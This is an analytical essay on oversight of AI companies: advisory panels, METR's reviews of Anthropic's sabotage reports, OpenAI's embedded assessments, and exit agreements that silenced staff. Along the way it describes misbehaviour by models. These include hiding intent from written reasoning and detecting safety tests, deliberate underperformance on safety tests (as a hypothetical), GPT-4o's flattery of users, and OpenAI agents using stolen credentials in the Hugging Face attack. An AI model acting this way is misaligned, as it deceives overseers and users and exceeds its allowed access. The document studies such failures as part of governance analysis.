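The largest difference is job security. The US president and the Senate choose Fed governors, and a full term lasts 14 years. Regional presidents serve five-year terms and owe their jobs mainly to their own banks' directors. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for a year at a time. Even at the Fed, Lacker (2024) suspects that the governors' growing role in the search for regional presidents has helped to narrow the range of views on the committee. The effect should be stronger when the person who receives the advice also appoints the advisers, because a likely objector may never get onto the panel, and published minutes would not reveal that.

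It also changes whom the members want to impress. In Visser and Swank's model, members worry about outsiders who can't see into the room. An employee on a safety panel has at least as much reason to worry about the chief executive, who may hear exactly who objected even if the public doesn't, so secrecy does little to protect the employee. Publication might offer some protection, since dismissing someone a month after a public objection looks bad. It might also make the employee more timid, because a public objection would embarrass the chief executive as well as annoy him. The Fed's transcripts can't settle this, because Greenspan couldn't fire the people who disagreed with him.

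Outside experts can be intimidated by the other people in the room, even though they don't need the job. Visser and Swank retell the story of Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who advised President Kennedy before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Schlesinger doubted the plan but hesitated to say so in meetings, because he feared it would seem presumptuous for a college professor to contradict the heads of major government institutions. A psychologist meeting with a technology company's engineers might feel much the same.

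Publishing a vote count without names would probably avoid much of the damage to candour. The Fed's experience isn't direct evidence for this, since its transcripts name every speaker, but the arithmetic of the two-member example extends to larger groups. If seven advisers each have a 50% chance of being an expert and they split five to two, as in the invented vote on OpenAI's cybersecurity model, publishing only the count lowers an outsider's estimate that any given adviser is an expert from 50% to 47%. Publishing the names raises the estimate to 64% for the five in the majority and lowers it to 2% for the other two. Real outsiders would judge the two less harshly, because they know that experts make mistakes, but almost all of the reputational penalty comes from publishing the names. In a group of two or three, leaving out the names would help much less.

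The five-year delay wouldn't work well for AI safety panels either. Economists were still interested in 1993 interest-rate decisions in 1998, but a panel's views on a model the company withdrew four years ago would come too late for anyone using it. A shorter delay would make the record more useful but would probably make members more guarded, and nobody has measured that tradeoff.

A company that releases models every few weeks could learn more than the Fed's historians can by running an experiment. For a randomly chosen half of its releases, OpenAI could ask the members of its Safety Advisory Group to submit written evidence and a verdict before they meet. It could then count how many objections each half produces and how many of them turn out to be right.

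## Reviewers and advisers who are free to publish their disagreement

Anthropic published two reviews with its pilot sabotage report in October 2025, one by METR and one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. OpenAI began a larger experiment in November 2026, inviting four outside organisations to work inside the company and publish some of what they find. In both cases the outside critics are free to disagree publicly, but the company decides what they see and whether to invite them back.

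### How the 2025 review worked

The review began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR an uncut draft of the report, along with the cuts it proposed. METR also received the internal team's draft review, samples from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic let the reviewers discuss the model with Apollo Research, which had tested an early version.

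Anthropic chose the cuts, then asked METR to judge publicly whether they were reasonable and whether any hid something relevant to a disagreement. METR pressed for a summary of one cut passage about how far Opus 4's abilities had advanced beyond an earlier model's. Anthropic kept the details secret but added a note that it had shared an estimate of the increase in computing power behind the model. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and that an outsider has seen it, though METR couldn't verify the estimate.

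During the review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't taught the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may simply learn not to write them down. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. According to Bowman and colleagues, the review also contributed to changes in Anthropic's training that were intended to make its models' written reasoning a more reliable guide to what they are doing.

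METR had less success checking the company's answers independently. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact people privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person. METR also asked whether any whistleblowing had occurred over the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage.

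### The disagreements that survived

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published review lists 12, three of them significant, and some of the 12 are new. METR credits Anthropic with addressing many of its earlier points. A review should lead to such fixes, but as a result readers see mainly the disagreements left after two months of private revision.

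Besides its objection about "instinctual" bad aims, METR argued that the model might recognise a safety test without writing out any reasoning, which would make its good behaviour in Anthropic's tests less reassuring. METR's other significant complaint was that Anthropic had treated some kinds of sabotage as too complex for the model without explaining how it judged their complexity.

Outsiders can assess one of the minor objections more easily because they don't need to see any secret evidence. Anthropic had cited experiments in which researchers gave a model an odd tendency and auditors found it. METR replied that the tendency was so common and so easy to trigger that finding it was no surprise, and that the result was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch something rare or subtle.

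None of this changed METR's view that the risk was low. The internal team also endorsed the report's conclusion but doubted some of its evidence and arguments. Bowman and colleagues didn't accept every criticism and thought more time could have settled some of them, but they published without waiting for consensus. That was a good decision, because a company that waits for its reviewers to agree with a report will never publish a disagreement.

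Agreeing to publish criticism also carried fairly little risk for Anthropic in this case. The company had been selling Opus 4 since May and had determined that the model fell below the threshold at which its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, would require such a report (Anthropic, 2025). METR could have rejected every claim in the report without delaying a release. The pilot therefore gives little idea of how Anthropic would treat a reviewer who thought its next model was too dangerous to launch.

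### From a pilot to a regular practice

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version commits the company to publishing regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, to letting outsiders review versions with little or no redaction. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, so it could choose people who are unlikely to object.

METR recorded what had changed more clearly in its next review, of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of a version that Anthropic shared on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences between the reviews. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the March version, and promised a new review if the update materially affected METR's opinions. In the March edition of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026),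 METR still thought that more analysis would improve the report in places.

METR did the same with part of a broader risk report that Anthropic issued in February. It reviewed the text as it stood on 27 April and, separately, the text it expected after Anthropic's corrections. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned Anthropic's use of a survey, because METR's own research had found that people answer similar surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

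By November that possibility had become a public controversy. METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, and it prompted worries about how close the leading companies were to AI that improves itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Some people called for new regulation. METR's objection in the spring hadn't stopped anything, but its readers had known the argument for several months.

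These reviews have tended to arrive late. METR published its reviews of the Opus 4.6 report about five weeks after Anthropic released the model. The review of the February risk report didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had already built. A critic who publishes after a release can improve the next report, and perhaps the next model's safeguards, but can't advise on that release.

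METR has gained more freedom to publish since the pilot. Earlier arrangements required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve publication of its 2026 industry-wide report on them.

### What Altman promised and what OpenAI allowed

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September 2026, as thezvi recounts. Outsiders had usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explained that this was inadequate because the problems behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding evaluators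 "may not amount to much" if they lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, analyses the inner workings of models. It will work mainly to help OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish findings.

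*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in unusual detail and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI pays for computing power and provides equipment but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to the SSC, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

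That last term fills one of the gaps in the rules for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A director on the SSC can ask for Transluce's findings without already knowing that there are any.

The November terms are also better than those of a summer trial. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The table compares what each company could keep out of a review and whether the reviewers could tell readers about it.

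| Review | What the company could keep out | Could the reviewers disclose this? |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Confidential information | Yes; METR assessed the cuts to Anthropic's report in public |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | They could say the summary was partial, but couldn't independently disclose redactions |
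| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, and what employees told Apollo unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Yes, including a refusal to attest |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

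### The critics' objections

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might have seen what staff were worried about. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved for interviews approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Employees with serious objections therefore can't discuss them with Apollo in confidence, although they often know where to look for problems.

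thezvi noted a further omission: none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October also criticised the terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set different conditions for each assessor and often approved both the people who came in and the staff they could interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms Apollo and Transluce published support much of its criticism.

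OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme's area at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

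OpenAI has a reasonable case for some of these limits. AI companies worry that an evaluator could pass trade secrets to a rival, and none has much experience of giving outsiders access to its training systems. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't excuse the gap between the pilot and Altman's promise, because Altman had set his own standard of "employee-like access". OpenAI could have described the pilot as a first step towards that promise. Instead, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the work to a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

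### How much the company can still control

Suppose that in its fourth week Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests for deception gives a good score to an internal-only model that often misleads its users. Transluce asks for more records of the model's behaviour to find out why, and OpenAI refuses.

Transluce can publish that it asked and that OpenAI refused, and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. It must give the finding about the internal model to the SSC but keep it out of the public report. If a released model reveals the same weakness in the test, Transluce can publish that result, subject to redaction. If only the internal model reveals it, the public may learn that Transluce's conclusions are incomplete without learning that it found a deceptive model.

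Controlling access in this way restricts a reviewer more than redacting its report does. A reviewer can often describe the general nature of a cut passage, as METR did for Anthropic, but can't describe a document it doesn't know about. The right to publish refused requests helps only if the reviewer knows what to request. Interviews matter because they can reveal what to request, which is why Mother Jones objects to OpenAI choosing who is interviewed. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators spent just six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than human researchers'.

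Still, the right to publish a refusal is worth having. Financial auditors have a stronger version of it. Auditors who can't get enough evidence may have to qualify their opinion on a company's accounts or decline to give one, and lenders and regulators take notice. If Apollo published the equivalent, OpenAI would face embarrassment, but its customers could carry on as before. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. That right is probably the term most worth keeping if the companies later offer wider access in exchange for more secrecy.

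The prospect of renewal gives OpenAI indirect influence over its reviewer. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write up the first assessment while hoping for better terms in the second. A reviewer in that position could soften its criticism without any threat from OpenAI. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its decisions about what to publish. A contract that fixed the dates and access for several assessments in advance would reduce this pressure, since OpenAI couldn't respond to a harsh first report by cutting back the second assessment.

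Refusing payment helps less than it may seem to. Transluce doesn't need OpenAI's fee, but it studies AI models, so access to unreleased ones is itself a reward.

### Mathematicians who set their own terms

Some mathematicians have more control over their relationship with OpenAI. They formed an independent advisory group in September 2026, after the company approached some of them. Although the group isn't a safety body, its members may also see results that OpenAI hasn't released and may disagree with how the company presents them. They take no pay from OpenAI, choose their own members and are free to publish their views, but must keep unreleased results confidential.

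This group differs from the other arrangements mainly because it chooses its own members. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can veto individual Transluce staff, but it can't remove a mathematician it finds inconvenient from this group. It could stop consulting the group, but that would mean visibly breaking with all of its members rather than quietly replacing one.

The duty of confidentiality also restricts the mathematicians less than it does safety reviewers. Once OpenAI publishes a proof, anyone with the mathematical training can check it, so a member who had private doubts can explain them in full. A safety reviewer may never be able to do this, because the training records and internal models that support an objection can stay secret long after the company releases the product.

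Safety organisations would find it hard to demand the same terms. OpenAI wants mathematicians to take its results seriously, and they can continue their own work without OpenAI. METR and Apollo need access to the companies' models for much of their work. Safety organisations might bargain better if they agreed on minimum terms. Transluce has promised to document how its conditions compare with a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which should at least make it easier to see when one organisation accepts weaker terms than another.

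### Christiano's public doubts

Paul Christiano was free to publish his doubts on the day he joined OpenAI's oversight structure. He had led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021, and in September 2026 he joined the board of its controlling nonprofit and the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), published that month, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these figures were subjective.

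Christiano has more power than an adviser because the SSC can halt a release, though he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit he joined, welcomed him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, so OpenAI would find it awkward to complain about his opinions now. Disagreements that advisers publish before accepting a post are harder to treat later as disloyalty.

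But Christiano wrote about the whole industry, and said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. When he later spoke about the danger again, he said he wasn't speaking as a board member. This distinction lets him keep contributing to public debate without revealing the committee's business, but it also limits what listeners can learn from him. If he doubled his three-year estimate to 30% next spring, he might not be free to say whether public research or something he had seen at OpenAI had changed his mind.

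Christiano seems aware of the problem. He wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which implies his own presence on the committee shouldn't reassure anyone much.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o seemed off

OpenAI itself once published its advisers' doubts, after it had overruled them with bad results. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot excessively flattering. The chatbot praised poor ideas, validated users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the decision on 2 May in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

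By OpenAI's account, the update had done well in automated tests, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style but hadn't explicitly identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because the test results and user feedback were good. In its post, the company called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the measurements looked good.

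This disclosure is more useful than the company's explanation of why it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because it includes the objection, the evidence against it and the reason one outweighed the other. It omits how many testers were uneasy and what they wrote, and the testers didn't publish their own account. They might have remembered their warnings as stronger than "slightly off". They might also have been surprised to get so much credit, since a vague sense that a chatbot's tone is wrong is easy to have and probably leads nowhere most of the time.

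OpenAI could hardly have kept this failure quiet, because users were posting the chatbot's absurd compliments online within days. It had less reason to disclose the times it ignored its testers and nothing went wrong. Suppose testers object to 20 updates in a year, OpenAI releases all 20, and three turn out badly enough to require a public explanation. Outsiders would hear about only the three correct objections and might conclude that the company should always listen to its testers, while OpenAI, knowing about the other 17, might reasonably conclude the opposite. To settle the question, OpenAI would also have to publish the objections it had been right to overrule.

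## Exit agreements and company policies on speaking up

Until May 2024, an employee who left OpenAI and then published an objection the company had overruled could lose shares worth more than everything else they owned. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI's exit papers contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. She wrote, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2024), that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

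### How the agreement kept people quiet

Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote in a post quoted in Fortune (2024) that he signed his exit agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing" his vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later told the *New York Times* about Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, refused to sign. The newspaper reported that he was prepared to lose about $1.7 million, most of his net worth.

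On 22 May Piper published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, which North County Cruisers reposted. One letter gave leavers 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their shares, but in two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for more time to consult a lawyer, OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another leaver got legal advice and declined to sign. The company then threatened to exclude him from tender offers, the occasional events at which people can sell shares in a private company, which meant he would still own his shares but might never be able to sell them.

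Suppose a safety researcher leaves OpenAI with $300,000 in savings and vested shares worth $3 million, or 91% of her wealth. She has a week to decide whether to sign the exit agreement. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that OpenAI would really cancel her shares, refusing to sign would cost her $600,000 on average, twice her savings. Refusing would preserve her right to criticize the company, which she may never want to use. Most people in her position would sign, and by Piper's account most did.

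The pressure continues after she signs. If the company's value rises fivefold, she has $15 million at stake. She would therefore lose more money by speaking out as the company becomes more powerful, which is also when her warning would matter most.

Keeping the clause secret did further damage by misleading everyone else. Suppose 20 people leave in a year, ten who admire the company and ten who are alarmed by it, and all 20 sign. The ten admirers can praise OpenAI freely, while the other ten say nothing and can't explain why. Outsiders hear ten favourable accounts and no unfavourable ones, and they can't allow for the clause because they don't know about it.

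Anyone who left OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in early 2024 would presumably have received the same papers.

### The reversal

Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Piper found Altman's signature, dated April 2023, on the incorporation documents of the company that held the shares. The documents let OpenAI cancel the vested equity of a departing employee who didn't sign a release. They also let OpenAI decide who could take part in share sales.

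Fortune (2025) later reported on a court declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic. Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of these practices and his part in them. Markov worked for a competitor, and a signature doesn't prove that Altman read the clause. Still, it's hard to see how several executives could sign these papers over five years without any of them noticing the effect of the terms.

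On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo, quoted by NBC Los Angeles, that it had not cancelled their vested shares and never would. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement promises they had signed. OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers as well. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. The release excluded people with mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the leaver.

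Piper called this a huge step forward but noted that OpenAI hadn't yet promised to let its critics sell their shares. In June CNBC reported that the company would treat current and former employees alike in future sales.

### The securities complaint, and Anthropic's own clauses

In July 2024 a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, in a letter to investigate OpenAI's contracts. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the letter alleged that the agreements prohibited employees from telling the SEC about violations of securities law and made them give up any reward for doing so. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct such reports. OpenAI told the *Washington Post* that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such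 disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

This complaint concerned disclosures to the government, whereas Piper had exposed promises not to criticise OpenAI. A former employee whom OpenAI has released from such a promise may still believe that a confidentiality clause prevents them from showing a document to a government official. In a letter to Altman, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action over the complaint.

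Anthropic had also included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong in July 2024. He said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, that it was removing them, and that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about that. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his agreement had clearly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms.

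Anthropic's exit agreement was less coercive than OpenAI's, because departing employees could turn down a severance payment without losing shares they had already earned. But as at OpenAI, signers also had to keep the agreement secret, and it became public only after outsiders had started asking about such clauses across the industry.

### The right to warn

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Six signed anonymously. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that the group objected to the exit agreements and complained that OpenAI was putting growth ahead of safety, and that Kokotajlo accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles.

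1. A company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

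The last of these is the most contentious. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process. They argued that staff should remain free to go to the public if no such process exists. Publishing confidential information is therefore a last resort, which a company can largely avoid by setting up a process that works.

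Companies have serious grounds for resisting even this. A description of how a model gets around its safeguards is plainly about risk, but criminals can also use it until somebody fixes the problem. An account of a new training method may warn of a danger and also help competitors. Experts also disagree about what counts as a risk. Goldman (2024) noted in *Exodus at OpenAI* that several prominent researchers, including Meta's then chief scientist Yann LeCun, thought the fears of AI safety staff were overblown. To them, an employee who leaked secrets to warn of a machine takeover would be damaging a company over speculation. A company that feared such leaks might also share less with its safety staff, leaving them less able to warn about risks.

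The hardest problem is deciding when a process has failed. Suppose an engineer reports that a model seems to be deliberately underperforming on safety tests. After two months, the board's investigators reply that they looked into it and consider the risk acceptable. The engineer may think the process failed because it reached the wrong answer, while the company will think it worked. The letter doesn't settle this. A rule that let employees publish whenever they lost an argument would remove most of the confidentiality duty.

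Many security researchers report a software flaw privately and give the company a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish. The deadline stops a company from burying a report by never answering it, though it can't resolve an honest disagreement about risk. An AI company could adopt the same rule for staff disclosures to a regulator, which would endanger its secrets much less than disclosures to the press.

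### What five companies promise now

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the most recent comparison of company policies. The institute, a nonprofit working to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence until early June 2026, including companies' answers to a questionnaire. The table also draws on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies' published rulebooks for dangerous models. "None found" means that the institute gave the company no credit, which may only be because it lacked information.

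| | Who receives a concern | Can it be anonymous? | Is there a route to the board? | Going outside | Is the policy public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Directors, compliance staff, lawyers, HR or an outside hotline | Yes | Yes | Protects reports to enforcement agencies; confidentiality clauses may limit public disclosure | Yes |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, and other channels | Yes | Yes, if the report concerns that officer | Explains how to report externally; no protection found for going to the media | Yes, for breaches of its safety policy; a broader policy is internal |
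| Google DeepMind | Channels in Google's code of conduct | No secure anonymous channel found | Yes, for complaints about executives | Protects external reports and, in some cases, disclosure to the media | Only the code of conduct |
| Meta | Existing complaint channels; under a planned AI protocol, executives responsible for AI | Yes, under the planned protocol | None found | Explains how to report externally; no protection found for going to the media | Only a summary in its code of conduct |
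| xAI | A designated overseer | None found | None found | Protects reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety | No |

OpenAI's answers are the easiest to apply to an outvoted SAG member. The company told the institute that its Raising Concerns Policy covers credible safety concerns even if nobody has broken a rule, as well as pressure to compromise safety standards. A member who thought a release was reckless could therefore use the policy even if the chair had followed every procedure. But OpenAI did not select the questionnaire's option for misleading communications about AI to regulators, evaluators or the public, so a member complaining that the company had misrepresented the group's advice would have to use another heading.

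OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and provide updates within 30. It didn't choose the options of a final answer within 90 days and a right to go to the board or a regulator if the company misses its deadlines. Without a deadline for a final answer, an employee can't easily show that the process has failed.

OpenAI also left former employees off the policy's list of people protected from retaliation. The exit agreements showed that the company could still retaliate against former employees by threatening their shares.

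The table oversimplifies anonymity. OpenAI accepts anonymous reports, but the institute gave it no credit on whether investigators can reply securely, while Anthropic got full marks. An investigator who can't ask a follow-up question may have to drop a report that one more detail would have made convincing.

Under Meta's planned protocol, reports would ultimately go to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. If the chief AI officer had approved the release being reported, the complaint would go to the person whose decision it challenged.

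The promises about criticism differ more than the reporting channels do. OpenAI told the institute that it now has non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements with particular people. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict public statements, but they make exceptions for internal reports and regulators. Anthropic has promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and Stelling and colleagues found no other company that had done so. Anthropic could still restrict criticism on other subjects, such as how it treats its staff. When it added this commitment to its safety policy in October 2024, it also promised that no non-disparagement clause would forbid people from disclosing the clause itself, which answered Nanda's complaint.

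Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who published a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling prohibits her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. A Meta researcher considering speaking out has probably heard of the case, although it isn't about AI safety.

### What the scores measure

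For its policy scores, the Future of Life Institute rated each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five areas, such as reporting channels and protection from retaliation. It drew most of the items from international standards and gave no points where it had no information. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much, particularly since Google DeepMind's score is based largely on questionnaire answers about a policy outsiders can't read.

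Stelling and colleagues instead looked for written commitments in each company's safety framework and scored them as percentages. On "speak-up culture", one of their 65 criteria, Anthropic received 90%, xAI 75% and OpenAI 25%. xAI scored well because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers. The index ranks xAI far below OpenAI because the index also covers who investigates, how quickly and with what safeguards. OpenAI lost marks in the study because its framework didn't promise not to retaliate, although a separate OpenAI policy forbids retaliation. The index is therefore the better guide to how a channel is supposed to work, and the study to what a company has written into the rules it publishes for its most dangerous models.

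Neither score measures how a company behaves. Meta earned a respectable 4.7 for its policies while enforcing its agreement with Wynn-Williams, and the institute criticised this contradiction. The institute assesses companies' track records separately, and its latest review ended four months before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

### Do employees trust the channels?

People outside the companies don't seem to know whether staff feel safe raising concerns. The institute's standard for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No AI developer appears to have published such a survey. All nine companies in the index scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, and none had committed to watching for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends. By contrast,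 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied its own employees' fear of reprisal.

Without a survey, it's hard to interpret a company's statement that it has received no complaints. Suppose 60% of employees know about a reporting channel and half of those trust it enough to use it. Each person who sees a problem then has a 30% chance of reporting it. If only one person sees the problem, there is a 70% chance that the company hears nothing. Even if five people see it and decide independently, there is a 17% chance that all five stay silent. Anthropic's statement to METR that it had received no reports of breaches related to sabotage was mildly reassuring, but it would have been more informative with figures on how many staff knew where to report one.

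A survey should ask separately whether employees know about a hotline and whether they trust it, because the remedies differ. A company can quickly tell employees that the hotline exists, but it can convince them that using it is safe only by treating callers well and letting other employees see that it does.

### Have outside advisers signed similar clauses?

The index's questionnaire covered employment, separation and settlement agreements. A psychologist on OpenAI's well-being council may have none of these, so the company's answer that it rarely uses non-disparagement clauses doesn't necessarily apply to its advisers. OpenAI did say that its whistleblowing policy protects contractors and research collaborators from retaliation, and those groups might include council members. But a company that no longer wants an adviser can stop inviting them to meetings, and it would be very hard to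 prove that this was retaliation.

Axon's ethics board, Apollo and Transluce all accepted confidentiality duties that left them some freedom to criticise. The terms for OpenAI's council aren't public, so its members may have signed no promise about criticism, a limited one, or one as strict as the company's old exit agreement. No member has mentioned such a clause, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because people who left OpenAI didn't mention theirs for several years either.

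OpenAI could settle this, without revealing any trade secrets, by publishing a blank copy of whatever agreement it asks advisers to sign.

### Rules that nobody signs

Contracts are only part of what keeps people quiet. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what research the company considered appropriate to publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on work about AI risk. He also thought that majority opinion and the company's incentives shaped which views seemed reasonable at OpenAI. The company responded that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial. Kokotajlo had already left and was a committed critic, but his description fits the experiments on conformity, and changing the exit agreements would not fix the problem he describes.

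Former employees also have loyalties to their colleagues. Kokotajlo still had friends working on safety at OpenAI, and many people who leave one AI company hope to work with the same colleagues at another. Some may decide never to quote a private conversation or message without the other person's permission. This is a decent rule that probably makes safety discussions inside the company more candid.

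The rule also makes a former employee's account much harder to check. Altman's first apology didn't free anyone from their promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company announced that it would do so only after Piper published documents with executives' signatures, though anger among staff may have mattered as much. If a former member of the SAG wrote that five of seven colleagues had opposed a model's release, but wouldn't quote any of them, OpenAI could reply that the member had misremembered the meeting.

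## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026 and the letter to its oversight bodies

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs, which included talking to outside safety organisations. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. A week later the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. None of those bodies appears to have replied publicly.

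### The summer before

Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate July's Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

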